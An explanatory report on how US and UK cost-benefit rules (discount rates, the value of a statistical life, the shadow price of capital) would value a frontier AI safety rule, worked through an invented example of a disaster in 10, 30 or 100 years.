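# How government cost-benefit rules value AI catastrophe

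## How governments compare costs and benefits, and what makes a default a value choice

Cost-benefit analysis is a method for deciding whether a public project or regulation is worth having. An analyst lists the measure's effects on people, puts a money value on as many of them as possible, and compares the gains with the costs. Governments have long used it on roads, clean-air standards and health programmes. The same method and standard numbers apply when an official proposes a safety rule for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems). The main benefit of such a rule may be a lower chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning mass death or human extinction caused by an AI system or by someone misusing one.

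Budget offices and finance ministries set the defaults that analysts use for how steeply to discount the future, what monetary value to place on preventing a death, and whose losses to count. Some of these defaults rest on evidence, but others settle ethical questions that a reader of the finished analysis may never notice.

### The analysis and the documents behind it

A regulatory impact analysis sets out the costs and benefits of a proposed rule and compares it with the alternatives, including doing nothing. In the United States, Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires agencies to write these analyses. Agencies send their significant draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and the most expensive rules need a full analysis. PolicyRisk's *OMB Circular A-4*, an online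 guide to the process, puts the threshold at $100 million or more in annual economic impact.

OMB Circular A-4 contains the instructions for writing the analysis. OMB has issued such guidance since the 1980s, and the version now in force dates from 2003. In its *Preamble* to a 2023 draft revision, OMB wrote that the analysis is meant to help policymakers reach sound decisions and to help the public, Congress and the courts understand the effects of those decisions.

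The British counterpart is the Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on what it calls appraisal, which covers public spending and policy as well as regulation. Its influence extends beyond Whitehall departments. The Financial Conduct Authority must by law weigh the costs and benefits of its financial rules, and it uses the Green Book discount rate to do so, according to *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent study that the Treasury commissioned. Both the circular and the Green Book bind analysts as instructions from central government, though neither is a statute.

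### Present value

The costs of a safety rule mostly come early. Its benefits may come decades later, and an analyst cannot simply add the two together without first deciding how a dollar in 2056 compares with a dollar now. The usual tool is present value: a future amount reduced by a fixed percentage, the discount rate, for every year of delay. In symbols,

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

where B is the expected benefit (its size multiplied by its probability), r is the discount rate and t is the number of years until it arrives. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), a supplement to the Green Book, has tables that do the division. At the standard UK rate of 3.5 percent, a benefit of £1 million arriving in ten years has a present value of £708,900. If the same benefit arrives in thirty years, its present value is £356,300.

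The discount rate is real, meaning it excludes inflation, so analysts remove inflation from future amounts before discounting them. HM Treasury warns that adding an inflation rate to the discount rate gives a wrong answer. The net present value is the present value of the benefits minus that of the costs. The benefit-cost ratio is the benefits divided by the costs. The ratio is less reliable because it changes if an analyst records an avoided harm as a smaller cost instead of as a benefit, while the net present value stays the same.

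Because the reduction compounds, a small difference in the rate makes a large difference to the present value of distant benefits, so the basis for the rate matters. A benefit of £1 million a century away is worth about £370,000 today at 1 percent and about £52,000 at 3 percent.

### The Ramsey rule

One answer goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who asked in 1928 how much a nation ought to save. The version that governments use can be derived in a few steps. Suppose a government can spend a small amount p today to produce a benefit b in year t. Average consumption per person is c₀ now and will be c_t in year t. U′(c) is the wellbeing that one more pound brings to someone whose consumption is c.

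Spending p today costs p × U′(c₀) in wellbeing. The later benefit brings b × U′(c_t). The government may also give later wellbeing less weight for no other reason than that it is later; if it does so at a rate of δ per year, the later gain shrinks by a factor of e^(−δt). This δ is pure time preference. The most the government should be willing to pay is the p at which loss and gain balance:

p × U′(c₀) = b × e^(−δt) × U′(c_t)

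The next step needs some assumption about how fast an extra pound loses value as people grow richer. The standard one is U′(c) = c^(−μ), which means that a 1 percent rise in consumption lowers the value of an extra pound by about μ percent. Economists call μ the elasticity of marginal utility. With μ = 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich. If consumption per person then grows at a steady rate g, the ratio of U′(c_t) to U′(c₀) is e^(−μgt), and the balance becomes

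p = b × e^(−(δ + μg)t)

This is the present-value formula again, in its continuous form, and the discount rate in it is

r = δ + μg

This is the Ramsey rule, which gives two reasons for discounting. The first is that society prefers to have benefits sooner rather than later. The second is that people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra pound will benefit them less than it would benefit us. Without growth, the second reason disappears. The Treasury's current values of 0.5 percent for δ, 1 for μ and 2 percent for g give a rate of 2.5 percent. The Treasury then adds one percentage point for catastrophic risk, which brings its discount rate to 3.5 percent.

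Freeman and Groom count ten assumptions needed to get from the general theory of present value to the Green Book's formula. These include that analysts know future growth with certainty, that growth never changes, and that the project is small compared with total consumption. Freeman and Groom defend the rule as a useful simplification, and they quote with approval an expert who told them that one can believe in the Ramsey framework without believing in the Ramsey rule.

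The full discount rate, δ + μg, applies to consumption and to anything an analyst has converted into money, while wellbeing is discounted at δ alone. How much a death in fifty years counts therefore depends significantly on whether the analyst treats it as a loss of money or as a loss of wellbeing.

### Social preference or market return

A rate built in this way is called a social time preference rate. It expresses how society weighs consumption now against consumption later. The rival approach sets the discount rate at the opportunity cost of capital, which is the return forgone when money is not invested privately. A dollar that a government taxes or borrows, or that a company spends on complying with a rule, might otherwise have gone into private investment, so on this view a public measure should yield at least as much as that investment would have.

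Britain has based its discount rate on social time preference since 2003, while American guidance relies mainly on market returns. Under OMB's 2003 circular, agencies report results at two discount rates: 7 percent, an estimate of the pre-tax return on private capital, and 3 percent, an average real yield on long-term government bonds. OMB presented the 3 percent rate as a measure of social time preference, but Freeman and Groom class it with the market approach because OMB derived it from bond yields and did not specify an underlying view of social welfare.

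Lucas (2023), whom Freeman and Groom quote at length, argues for market rates because prices are observable and open to audit, whereas a rate from a welfare model lets analysts with little accountability make part of a public decision. An official rate far from the market rate also creates inconsistencies. A ten-year government bond that pays £2 every six months and yields 5 percent in the market costs £92.21, but the same payments are worth £104.45 at the Green Book rate. By its own method, the Treasury would gain £12.24 in social value from each such bond it bought back. Taken further, the same reasoning would justify nationalising every industry because of the discount rate alone.

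One argument against using bond yields as discount rates is that people who buy bonds are managing their own money. They may think differently when they vote on something that affects their grandchildren's generation, and people not yet born do not trade at all. Yields also move for reasons that have little to do with anyone's view of the future. Real yields on British government bonds were negative for much of the 2010s and early 2020s. Used as discount rates, they would make a benefit next decade worth more than the same benefit today. Freeman and Groom attribute the negative yields largely to central bank purchases and pension regulation.

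They propose estimating social time preference, with market returns as one source of evidence about its size. In their survey, 68 percent of 109 respondents preferred social time preference, 10 percent preferred opportunity cost, and the rest were unsure. These percentages are a rough guide at best, because the survey was open to anyone and they circulated it through social media and professional networks. Among the 14 invited experts, as many were unsure as favoured social time preference.

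Broughel (2023) commented on the draft American revision for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group. He argues that even under the market approach, the rate at which present consumption exchanges for future consumption is "an ethical choice, not an objective one", and that OMB could as defensibly have drawn its number from a hat. The comparison with a hat goes too far, because an average bond yield is a measurement and carries information about what savers accept in return for waiting. But Broughel is right that the choice is ethical, because bond data cannot establish that the terms savers accept for themselves ought to govern what one generation does for another.

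### The value of a statistical life

To include deaths in the calculation, governments give them a money value based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and that each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call this amount, $10 million per expected death avoided, the value of a statistical life, or VSL. It applies only to small changes in risk spread over many people, and is not a price that anyone in the example has put on their own life or on that of any identifiable person. Most people would give all they had to escape certain death.

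### A test for value choices

Discount rates and VSLs each combine several parameters, some factual and some value choices. A parameter counts here as a value choice if people who agree on all the facts could still reasonably set it differently. Those facts include ones nobody knows yet, such as how fast the economy will grow over the next thirty years. Otherwise, every uncertain forecast would count as a value choice.

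Pure time preference, δ, is the clearest case of a value choice, because two economists who share every forecast and data set can still disagree about it. One sets δ at zero because she thinks a year of good health matters equally whenever someone enjoys it. Ramsey held this view and called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". The other sets δ above zero because he agrees with Kenneth Arrow that a generation may give some priority to its own members while still owing something to later ones. He might add that a δ near zero can oblige people today to save enormous amounts for descendants who will be richer than they are.

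No observation could show which economist is mistaken, and both positions have awkward implications. In an economy without growth, a planner who sets δ at zero is indifferent between opening a hospital this year and opening it in a thousand years. If δ is 0.5 percent, one hospital today is worth about two in 140 years. Freeman and Groom, who use this example, think most people would take the one today without hesitation.

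Experts disagree about δ. In a 2018 survey of economists by Drupp and colleagues, the mean recommendation was about 1.1 percent, the median was 0.5 percent and the most common answer was zero. Freeman and Groom recommend keeping 0.5 percent, partly because it is the median both in that survey and in their own. Using the median is sensible when people disagree, but it is still an ethical opinion, and a different panel could give a different median.

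Past growth is not a value choice. HM Treasury reports that British consumption per person grew by an average of 2.2 percent a year between 1949 and 2016, and by about 1.7 percent between 1996 and 2016. These figures cover different periods, so anyone who accepts the national accounts should accept both. It is hard to forecast which period is the better guide to future growth, but this is a disagreement about facts that can eventually be checked against later data.

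The elasticity μ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, is partly a factual matter and partly a value choice. A 2008 study by Layard and colleagues, using British reports of life satisfaction, puts μ at about 1.3. Groom and Maddison combined several kinds of UK evidence, including how steeply income tax rises with income, and arrived at about 1.5, but their estimate from insurance purchases alone was 2.19. Insurance purchases reflect households' fear of loss, while income tax rates reflect a parliament's ideas about fair taxation. Someone has to decide which of these is relevant to public policy, and the answer can't be determined from the data.

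The choice of μ is also partly ethical, because μ sets how much waste is acceptable when money moves from richer people to poorer ones. Suppose the recipient has half the consumption of the giver. With μ at 1, the transfer is worthwhile if less than half the money leaks away. With μ at 1.5, the tolerable leak is about 65 percent. Two people could agree on how income affects life satisfaction and still disagree about how much leakage to accept. Freeman and Groom choose 1.25, which they describe as a "deliberate social calibration"; the Treasury's current guidance uses 1.0. A higher μ gives more weight to the poor, and if growth continues, the poor are the people alive today. A higher μ therefore raises the discount rate and reduces the value placed on benefits to later generations, which may surprise egalitarians.

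### The worked case

An invented example shows what each default does. In it, the government of a country about the size of the United States is considering a safety rule for frontier AI developers. The rule would cost $5 billion, all of it today, and would cut 0.1 percentage point from the chance of an AI disaster that would kill 1 million residents. The example has three versions, in which the disaster would come 10, 30 or 100 years from now. Each later section changes one default and keeps the others the same.

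Cutting the probability of 1 million deaths by 0.1 percentage point avoids 1,000 expected deaths. At a round $13 million each, close to the figures that US departments use, the undiscounted benefit is $13 billion. The rule costs $5 billion, so it looks worthwhile. It reduces the risk of death for each of some 340 million residents by about 1 in 340,000, the sort of small risk that VSLs apply to, at a cost of about $15 per resident.

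The rest depends on discounting. If the disaster is ten years off, the benefit stays above $5 billion at any rate up to about 10 percent. At thirty years the limit is about 3.2 percent, and at a hundred years it is just under 1 percent. At thirty years, a difference of half a percentage point, the full value of the Treasury's δ, can therefore change the verdict.

The worked case also includes a probability, which a real analyst may not have. Calculating a present value requires a probability for every outcome. Freeman and Groom list catastrophic disruption from AI, alongside nuclear war and asteroid strikes, among the dangers to which it may be impossible to assign meaningful probabilities, and they consider discounting useless for such dangers. They also think officials have invoked this kind of uncertainty too readily, when estimating a probability was difficult but possible. The 0.1 percentage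 point in the worked case is an assumption, as is the constant $13 million, which ignores the possibility that people a century from now will be richer and willing to pay more for their safety.

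## The 7 percent discount rate in US regulatory analysis

In the worked example, the choice between OMB's 3 and 7 percent discount rates only changes whether benefits exceed costs when the disaster is thirty years away.

| Disaster in | Benefit at 3 percent | Benefit at 7 percent | Verdict on a $5 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $9.7 billion | $6.6 billion | passes at both rates |
| 30 years | $5.4 billion | $1.7 billion | passes at 3 percent, fails at 7 percent |
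| 100 years | $0.68 billion | $15 million | fails at both rates |

### Where the two rates came from

From 1972, OMB's Circular A-94, which covers federal programmes as well as regulation, prescribed a discount rate of 10 percent. OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992) lowered it to 7 percent, OMB's estimate of the pre-tax return on a marginal private investment. If a rule's main cost was to reduce business investment, agencies also had to show the result at a rate above 7 percent. OMB kept the 7 percent rate in its 1996 guidance on regulatory analysis, the forerunner of Circular A-4.

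The rate never applied to all federal activities. OMB used the Treasury's lower borrowing rates for leases and for investments that save the government money. A 1974 law ties the rate for Army Corps of Engineers water projects to the yield on long-term government securities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Benefit-Cost Analysis and the Discount Rate for the Corps of Engineers*.

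In 2003 OMB kept the 7 percent rate and added a second rate of 3 percent. It based the lower rate on ten-year Treasury notes, which had yielded an average of 8.1 percent since 1973 while consumer prices rose 5.0 percent a year. Savers therefore earned about 3.1 percent a year after inflation.

In a report to Congress, OMB (2003) also checked the 7 percent rate against new data by dividing the yearly income from American private capital by the value of that capital. Income meant profits, interest, rent, part of what the self-employed earn, and the taxes that fall on capital. The capital was buildings (including homes), equipment, inventories and land. The return averaged 6.7 percent between 1947 and 2001 and stayed between 5.2 and 8.3 percent every year. For corporations alone, the average was 9.1 percent. OMB dropped the 7 percent rate in its 2023 revision, as the National Law Review reported,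 but the rate returned in 2025 when the 2003 circular came back into force.

### The argument from displaced investment

Suppose a company spends a dollar on complying with a safety rule instead of investing it in a new factory. The factory would have produced about 7 cents a year after inflation and wear. The owners would have kept some of this and paid the rest in tax, but the tax would have funded public spending, so society loses the full 7 cents. If the rule brings benefits of only 5 cents a year, society would have done better with the factory.

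Discounting at 7 percent accounts for this. A permanent benefit of B dollars a year has a present value of B/0.07 dollars, which is more than a dollar only if the benefit is more than 7 cents a year.

If the company instead raises its prices and its customers cut their spending, the rule reduces consumption rather than investment, and the 3 percent rate is meant for that case. Most rules reduce some of both, and agencies seldom know the proportions, so OMB asks for results at both rates.

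This argument concerns a rule's costs, but the 7 percent rate mostly affects its benefits. In the worked case, the developers spend all $5 billion today, so discounting leaves that figure unchanged and reduces only the benefit.

*The Shadow Price of Capital* (Newell, Pizer and Prest, 2023) shows how far discounting at 7 percent can mislead. It considers a policy that uses up $1 of capital now and delivers $100 in a hundred years. At 3 percent, households value the $100 at $5.20 today. They give up the 7 cents a year that the capital would have earned, which is worth $2.33 today if those earnings would have continued forever. The policy therefore leaves them $2.87 better off, but an analyst who discounts at 7 percent values the $100 at 12 cents and rejects the policy.

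Both calculations assume that capital earns 7 percent. Newell and colleagues explain that discounting at 7 percent gives the right result if a rule's costs displace investment, its benefits don't add to investment, and those benefits arrive with the same timing as the lost returns would have. A rule that costs money now and prevents a disaster decades later has benefits with very different timing.

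The free-market critic Broughel also thinks the 2003 circular mishandled the opportunity cost of capital, which he says people sometimes confuse with the social discount rate.

### What the 7 percent contains

Another problem with the 7 percent rate is that it includes compensation for risk as well as for waiting. Investors in factories and shares want both, and OMB's rate is an average of their returns.

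Newell and colleagues try to separate the 7 percent return on capital into the parts due to risk, tax and waiting. They estimate that shareholders have received about 4 percentage points of extra return for bearing risk, which leaves a pre-tax return of about 3 percent. Tax on capital, at its historical average of 35 percent, takes about another point. The remaining 2 percent compensates investors for waiting and is close to the real return on safe government debt. If tax alone explained the gap between the 3 and 7 percent rates, the tax rate on capital would have to be 57 percent.

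This breakdown is rough because the 4-point risk premium comes from shares, while OMB's figure covers all private capital, including houses and assets that companies financed with safer debt. Subtracting all 4 points therefore probably removes too much. But some subtraction is surely right, because a risky 7 percent return isn't equivalent to a riskless 3 percent one. Whether a safety rule should have to earn a risk premium depends on how its benefits move with the rest of the economy, which OMB's average doesn't measure. The tax, however, belongs in the figure, because society loses the tax revenue as well as the owners' share when an investment doesn't happen.

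Market power may also inflate the 7 percent figure. The displacement argument concerns the return on the next dollar invested, but OMB's 2003 calculation gives the average return on all existing capital. A company with few competitors limits output to keep its prices high, so its next dollar of investment earns less than its average dollar. But society loses more than the company does when that investment is displaced, because customers would have gained from the extra output. OMB's data can't show how these effects balance.

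### Multiplying the cost instead

Economists worked out a more direct method in the 1960s and 1970s. The analyst estimates how much of a rule's cost comes out of investment, multiplies that part by the shadow price of capital, and then discounts everything at the consumption rate. The shadow price is the value today of all the consumption that one more dollar of investment would have produced.

OMB called this the analytically preferred method in 1992, but agencies needed OMB's agreement to use it instead of the 7 percent rate. In 2003, Myrick Freeman, an economist at Bowdoin College, told OMB that it should switch to the method. James Hammitt of Harvard thought the method wasn't ready for routine use. OMB agreed with both and kept the 7 percent rate.

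The multiplier needs four numbers: the consumption discount rate r_c, the return on investment r_i, the share of capital d that wears out each year, and the share s of the returns that people save. One missing dollar of capital would have produced r_i + d in the following year, before allowing for wear. People would have consumed a fraction 1 − s of that and reinvested the rest. Reinvestment makes up for part of the wear, so each year the gap in the capital stock shrinks to 1 − d + s(r_i + d) of its previous size. Adding up the lost consumption over all later years, discounted at r_c, gives

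shadow price = (1 − s)(r_i + d) / (r_c + d − s(r_i + d))

With OMB's rates of 3 and 7 percent, a savings rate of 22 percent, and capital that wears out at 10 percent a year, people lose about 13 cents of consumption in the first year, and that loss then shrinks by about 6 percent a year. The multiplier is 1.43, well below the 2.33 in the earlier example, because that example assumed capital never wears out.

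Newell and colleagues prefer a consumption rate of 2 percent and an investment return of 3.1 percent, which excludes the risk premium. With these rates, their multiplier is 1.12. They recommend using 1.1 and consider 1.1 to 1.2 a reasonable range.

OMB's draft revision of April 2023 proposed two values for the shadow price of capital, 1.0 for an open economy where foreign capital replaces whatever investment a rule displaces, and 1.2 for an economy with little foreign capital. The higher value seems to give displacement more weight than historical tax rates support. With the draft's consumption discount rate of 1.7 percent and the savings and depreciation figures above, the formula gives 1.1 at the historical capital tax rate of 35 percent and reaches 1.2 only if the tax rate is about 50 percent.

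In the worked case, suppose that the whole $5 billion displaces investment and the multiplier is 1.2, so the cost rises to $6 billion. At a 3 percent discount rate, the 10-year version of the rule still passes easily, but the 30-year version now fails because its benefit is $5.4 billion. The 30-year version would pass with any multiplier below about 1.07.

But complete displacement is an extreme assumption. Newell and colleagues suggest a default share of 22 percent, the American savings rate. At that share, the cost is $5.2 billion and the 30-year version passes. They would also apply the share to the benefits, which raises both sides in proportion and gives the same result as an ordinary 3 percent analysis. The 100-year version fails with any multiplier because the 3 percent rate has already cut its benefit to $0.68 billion.

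Discounting the benefit at 7 percent instead of 3 percent has the same effect on whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test as multiplying its cost by 1.5 if the disaster is ten years away, by 3.1 at thirty years and by 45 at a hundred. The ten-year multiplier is close to the 1.43 that the formula gives for OMB's two rates, so the 7 percent rate is a tolerable shortcut for near-term dangers when a rule displaces only investment. At a hundred years, it overstates the cost of lost capital by a factor of more than 30.

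### The case for a rate based on capital returns

Some economists still defend a rate near 7 percent. They argue that the money for a public project would otherwise have been partly invested and partly consumed, so the project should earn a blend of the returns on those two uses.

Richard Zerbe makes this case in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, drawing on a 2011 paper he wrote with David Burgess. They concluded that public investment should earn 7 percent on average, and between 6 and 8 percent for typical projects. As an invented example of the blend, suppose private capital earns 8.5 percent, consumption is discounted at 3.5 percent, and 70 percent of a project's money comes from private investment and the rest from consumption. The required return is then 7 percent. Burgess and Zerbe accept a rate as low as 3.5 percent for a project that affects only consumption.

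Other economists doubt that analysts should rely on one low rate, though they don't necessarily want 7 percent. Blomquist (2024), a peer reviewer of the 2023 draft, collected the reviewers' remarks. Joseph Aldy found a lower main rate reasonable but worried that a single rate would hide how uncertain the right one is. Blomquist wanted at least one alternative, partly because many people face interest rates far above 1.7 percent. He cited Arnold Harberger and Glenn Jenkins, who judge that a rate covering all members of society is well above 2 or 3 percent. These are good reasons to show several rates, but they don't solve the problem of timing.

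The reply to that problem is that the money could be invested instead. A government that wants to help people a century from now could invest a dollar today at 7 percent and give them $868, while the policy in the example from Newell and colleagues delivers only $100. In 2003, OMB applied the same reasoning to deaths, arguing that money used up by a rule now could earn a return, and a later government could spend the larger sum on saving more lives.

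This reasoning is correct if somebody reinvests everything for a hundred years. In practice, people consume most of what capital earns, and capital wears out. On the figures behind the 1.43 multiplier, about half of the missing capital would have disappeared within ten years anyway, and almost all of it within a century. Owners of companies may save more than the average household, but raising the savings rate from 22 to 40 percent increases the multiplier only to 1.65. An agency that rejects a safety rule also does not set up a fund for the people the rule would have protected. Even if it did, the fund could not compensate anyone who died in the disaster.

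The blended rate makes most sense for projects such as roads, whose benefits begin soon and arrive year by year, like the returns on the investment those projects displace. It is a poor guide to whether preventing a distant disaster is worthwhile.

### When the displaced investment is in AI

The rule in the worked case would apply to AI developers, whose investors may expect to earn much more than 7 percent. In 2003, OMB said that a rate above 7 percent might suit a rule that displaces a lot of high-return private capital.

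At a discount rate of 20 percent, the present value of avoiding 1,000 expected deaths is $2.1 billion if the disaster is ten years away, so the rule fails the cost-benefit test. If the disaster is a hundred years away, the present value is $157, and it is hard to believe that anyone would defend that figure as a judgement about the lives at stake.

The shadow price avoids this absurdity, but the rule still fails. With an investment return of 20 percent, a consumption rate of 3 percent and the other figures unchanged, the multiplier is 3.7. The $5 billion then counts as $18 billion, more than the undiscounted benefit of $13 billion, so the rule fails in all three versions. Even the 10-year version fails once the return passes about 11 percent. High returns on AI investment would therefore be a serious objection to the rule under either method. In a 2023 comment letter, the Manhattan Institute,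 a conservative think tank, asked OMB to let the shadow price vary with the regulation, which would allow an agency to count those high returns.

The strength of the objection depends on facts about AI investment that the standard figures don't capture, such as how fast equipment loses value and how much developers reinvest. If equipment loses 30 percent of its value a year instead of 10, the missing capital would soon have been worth little anyway, so the multiplier falls to 1.8 and the 10-year version passes again. Reinvestment raises the multiplier. If developers reinvested half of what their capital produced, with returns still at 20 percent and depreciation at 10 percent, the lost capital would grow faster than discounting shrinks it, and the formula would have no finite answer. Returns that high would fall as AI capital became plentiful, so an analyst would need to model the fall instead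 of assuming a constant 20 percent.

The loss to society also depends on what the $5 billion displaces. Some of it might come out of dividends or salaries. Investors who put less into AI might put more into something else, in which case society loses only the difference between the two returns.

The return to investors can be higher or lower than the return to society. It may include compensation for risk and profits taken from rivals, and it leaves out harm to others and what users gain beyond the price they pay. Mark Eads of the Environmental Protection Agency argued in 2003 that 7 percent was too high because private investment causes pollution damage that its owners don't pay for. OMB replied that he had not shown the damage to be large enough to lower the rate significantly. For AI, the damage that owners don't pay for includes the disaster that the rule is meant to prevent. An analyst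 can subtract that damage from the return on AI investment or count its prevention as a benefit of the rule, but doing both would count it twice.

### Deaths and later generations in the 2003 guidance

When OMB consulted on the 2003 circular, several people, including Georgetown law professor Lisa Heinzerling and Senator Daniel Akaka, objected to discounting deaths at all. They argued that a life, unlike money, can't earn interest in a bank.

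OMB answered with the reinvestment argument and two others. In one, OMB compared saving 10,000 lives within 15 years with saving 10,000 lives in 50 years. At a discount rate of zero the two are equally good, but OMB thought it common sense to prefer saving the lives sooner. That preference is pure time preference, and so a value choice, even if it is widespread.

The other argument is known as the Keeler-Cretin paradox, after two analysts at the RAND Corporation. Suppose an agency discounts costs at 3 percent a year but doesn't discount lives. Delaying a life-saving programme by a year then lowers its discounted cost without reducing the value of the lives saved. Waiting another year always looks better, so the agency never starts the programme. OMB concluded that costs and lives should be discounted at the same rate.

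The paradox is a good reason to use a common discount rate when the same programme will still be available later at the same price. It is a weaker reason when a rule targets a particular danger, because the disaster may happen while the government waits. It also doesn't justify choosing 7 percent over 3 percent or 1 percent.

OMB's draft had let agencies use a rate as low as 1 percent for effects on later generations. Some commenters wanted zero. Another suggested 1 percent, pointing out that a benefit that continues forever has infinite value at a zero rate, and arguing that any rate above 1 percent would reduce benefits beyond a few decades to almost nothing. By contrast, one commenter wanted OMB to leave ethics out and rely on market rates. Another objected that a rate below 3 percent would transfer wealth from people today to descendants who would probably be richer.

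OMB concluded that the question was one of "both economics and fairness". Under the final circular, an agency whose rule has important effects across generations may add a calculation at a lower positive rate, but it must still report results at 3 and 7 percent. Agencies must also publish the undiscounted benefits and costs for each year. Even at 1 percent, the rule's benefits in the worked case would be worth $4.8 billion if the disaster were a hundred years away, slightly less than the rule's cost.

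## The 2023 revision of US guidance and its repeal in 2025

In November 2023 OMB replaced the 3 and 7 percent discount rates with a default of 2 percent and lowered the rate further for effects more than about half a century away. In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to withdraw the new circular and bring back the old one.

### From 3 percent to 2 percent

OMB derived the 2 percent rate much as it had derived the 3 percent rate in 2003. It treated ten-year Treasury debt as a riskless way for people to trade present spending for future spending, and averaged the real yield over thirty years. For 1993 to 2002, it subtracted consumer price inflation from the yield on ordinary Treasury notes, as before. For 2003 to 2022, it used Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is already real. The average was 1.7 percent, according to OMB's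 *Default Social Rate of Time Preference Estimates* (2023).

OMB then added 0.3 percentage points because it preferred to measure inflation with the personal consumption expenditures index. That index tends to show lower inflation than the consumer price index, which makes the bonds' real return higher. The April 2023 draft had proposed 1.7 percent (Febrizio, Hay and Xie 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*).

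Newer data therefore explain most of the change. Adjusted for consumer price inflation, the thirty-year average yield fell from 3.1 to 1.7 percent, and switching to a different price index offset only a small part of that drop. It is harder to know whether the low yields will last. If they were due in large part to Federal Reserve policy that has since ended, 3 percent could be the better rate for the coming decades. OMB planned to recalculate the rate every three years, starting in 2026, so a lasting rise in yields would have raised it slowly.

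At a constant discount rate of 2 percent, the benefit in the worked case is $10.7 billion if the disaster is ten years away, $7.2 billion at thirty years and $1.8 billion at a hundred. The rule costs $5 billion, so it passes at ten and thirty years but fails at a hundred. The 30-year case passes even if the whole cost displaces investment and the analyst multiplies that cost by 1.2, the highest shadow price of capital that OMB suggested. At 3 percent, it failed that test.

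### Why the rate falls after 2079

The longest Treasury bond runs for thirty years, and no market price shows what return people would accept over a century. OMB published a schedule of declining discount rates for effects in the distant future.

| Years | Discount rate |
|---|---|
| 2023–2079 | 2.0 percent |
| 2080–2094 | 1.9 percent |
| 2095–2105 | 1.8 percent |
| 2106–2115 | 1.7 percent |
| 2116–2125 | 1.6 percent |
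| 2126–2134 | 1.5 percent |
| 2135–2143 | 1.4 percent |
| 2144–2153 | 1.3 percent |
| 2154–2163 | 1.2 percent |
| 2164–2172 | 1.1 percent |

Each rate applies only to the years beside it. An analyst discounting a benefit received in 2100 uses 1.8 percent for the last six years, 1.9 percent for the fifteen before that, and 2 percent for the rest.

The discount rates fall for more distant benefits because future interest rates are uncertain. Suppose the right rate for the next century is either 1 percent or 3 percent, with equal chances. A benefit of $1 million in a hundred years is worth about $370,000 today in the first case and $52,000 in the second, an average of $211,000. Discounting at 2 percent, the average of the two rates, gives only $138,000. The single rate that produces $211,000 is about 1.6 percent. The equivalent rate is 1.95 percent over ten years and 1.3 percent over two hundred.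 It moves towards 1 percent because the 3 percent case contributes less to the average as the benefit gets further away.

This works only if a high or low rate tends to persist. If the rate changed at random every year, high and low years would largely cancel out and the long-run rate would stay close to 2 percent. OMB therefore built persistence into its model. It simulated 100,000 paths for the interest rate, each with a slow trend and a shorter cycle. The trend moves up or down by a typical 0.2 points a year and does not tend to return to its starting point, so after a century it could well be 2 points away. The cycle mostly fades within a decade. OMB averaged the discount factors across all the paths and calculated the yearly rates that would produce that average.

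OMB did not let the simulated rate go below zero. Real yields can be negative, so without this floor the schedule would have fallen faster.

Averaging future values instead of present values gives the opposite result, a discount rate that rises with the horizon. A dollar invested for a century grows to $2.70 at 1 percent and $19.22 at 3 percent. The average is $10.96, equivalent to steady growth of 2.4 percent. An analyst who compares projects by their expected value a hundred years from now would therefore discount at more than 2 percent. The argument for a falling rate also requires that low interest rates go with slow growth. If growth is slow, people will be poorer and an extra dollar will do more good, so the low-rate scenario deserves extra weight. OMB gave a related reason, that uncertainty about long-run growth is itself a motive to save more for the future.

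The schedule makes little difference in the worked case. For an analysis done in 2026 of a disaster a hundred years away, it raises the benefit from $1.8 billion to $2.0 billion, because the rate stays at 2 percent for the first 53 of those years. To cover its cost, the rule would still have to cut the probability of the disaster by 0.25 percentage point, rather than the 0.1 assumed. The schedule matters more at longer horizons, raising the benefit by about half, from $0.7 billion to $1.1 billion, for a disaster in 2172, the last year in the table.

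### Certainty equivalents and the risk premium

The 2 percent rate compensates people for waiting but not for bearing risk. OMB wanted agencies to account for risk in the benefits themselves, by calculating each uncertain benefit's certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed sum that the recipient would value equally. In OMB's example, building owners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to receive in claims. The difference measures how much they dislike the risk, and an agency can add it to the expected losses that a fire-safety rule prevents.

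OMB also supplied a formula for risks to income. Suppose a person has a probability p of being left with only a fraction α of their income. The analyst multiplies the expected loss by

([pα^(1−μ) + 1 − p]^(1/(1−μ)) − 1) / (pα − p)

where μ is the elasticity of marginal utility. OMB's default for μ, which it chose for weighting gains and losses by income, was 1.4, though it warned that estimates of risk aversion vary. With that value, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing half one's income counts as 1.6 times the expected loss. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 90 percent counts as 4.2 times. Analysts value deaths separately, through the VSL, so the formula does not change the $13 billion of undiscounted benefits in the worked case. It would add a good deal to the value of preventing an AI disaster that also ruined the survivors.

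For federal spending programmes, OMB let agencies add a risk premium of 1.1 percentage points and discount at 3.1 percent, as a simpler alternative to calculating certainty equivalents. OMB's *Appendix D* (2023) derives the premium by multiplying two numbers. The first is 2.5 percent, the extra return on business assets for bearing market risk. OMB estimated this from share prices between 1960 and 2022, with a downward adjustment because company borrowing makes shares riskier than the businesses behind them. The second is 0.45, OMB's estimate of how closely the benefits of government investment follow the market. OMB called this number a correlation, but the calculation uses it as a beta, which measures how strongly a project's benefits rise and fall with total consumption.

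The premium can also be negative. OMB's *Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis of Federal Programs* (2023), the revised Circular A-94, gives the example of spending on pandemic preparation, which may bring its largest benefits when people are worst off. An agency needed OMB's approval to use its own premium. If OMB had accepted a beta of −0.45 for a programme like the one in the worked case, the discount rate would have been 0.875 percent, the 100-year benefit would have been $5.4 billion, and the programme would have passed. But the −0.45 is invented, and beta could be positive if an AI disaster came during a boom that AI had caused.

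OMB did not extend the 1.1-point premium to regulation. It argued that many rules do the most good in bad times, and that much of their benefit comes from preventing deaths, the value of which depends little on the state of the economy. It thought the right premium for many regulations was close to zero or negative.

### Catastrophic and unlikely events

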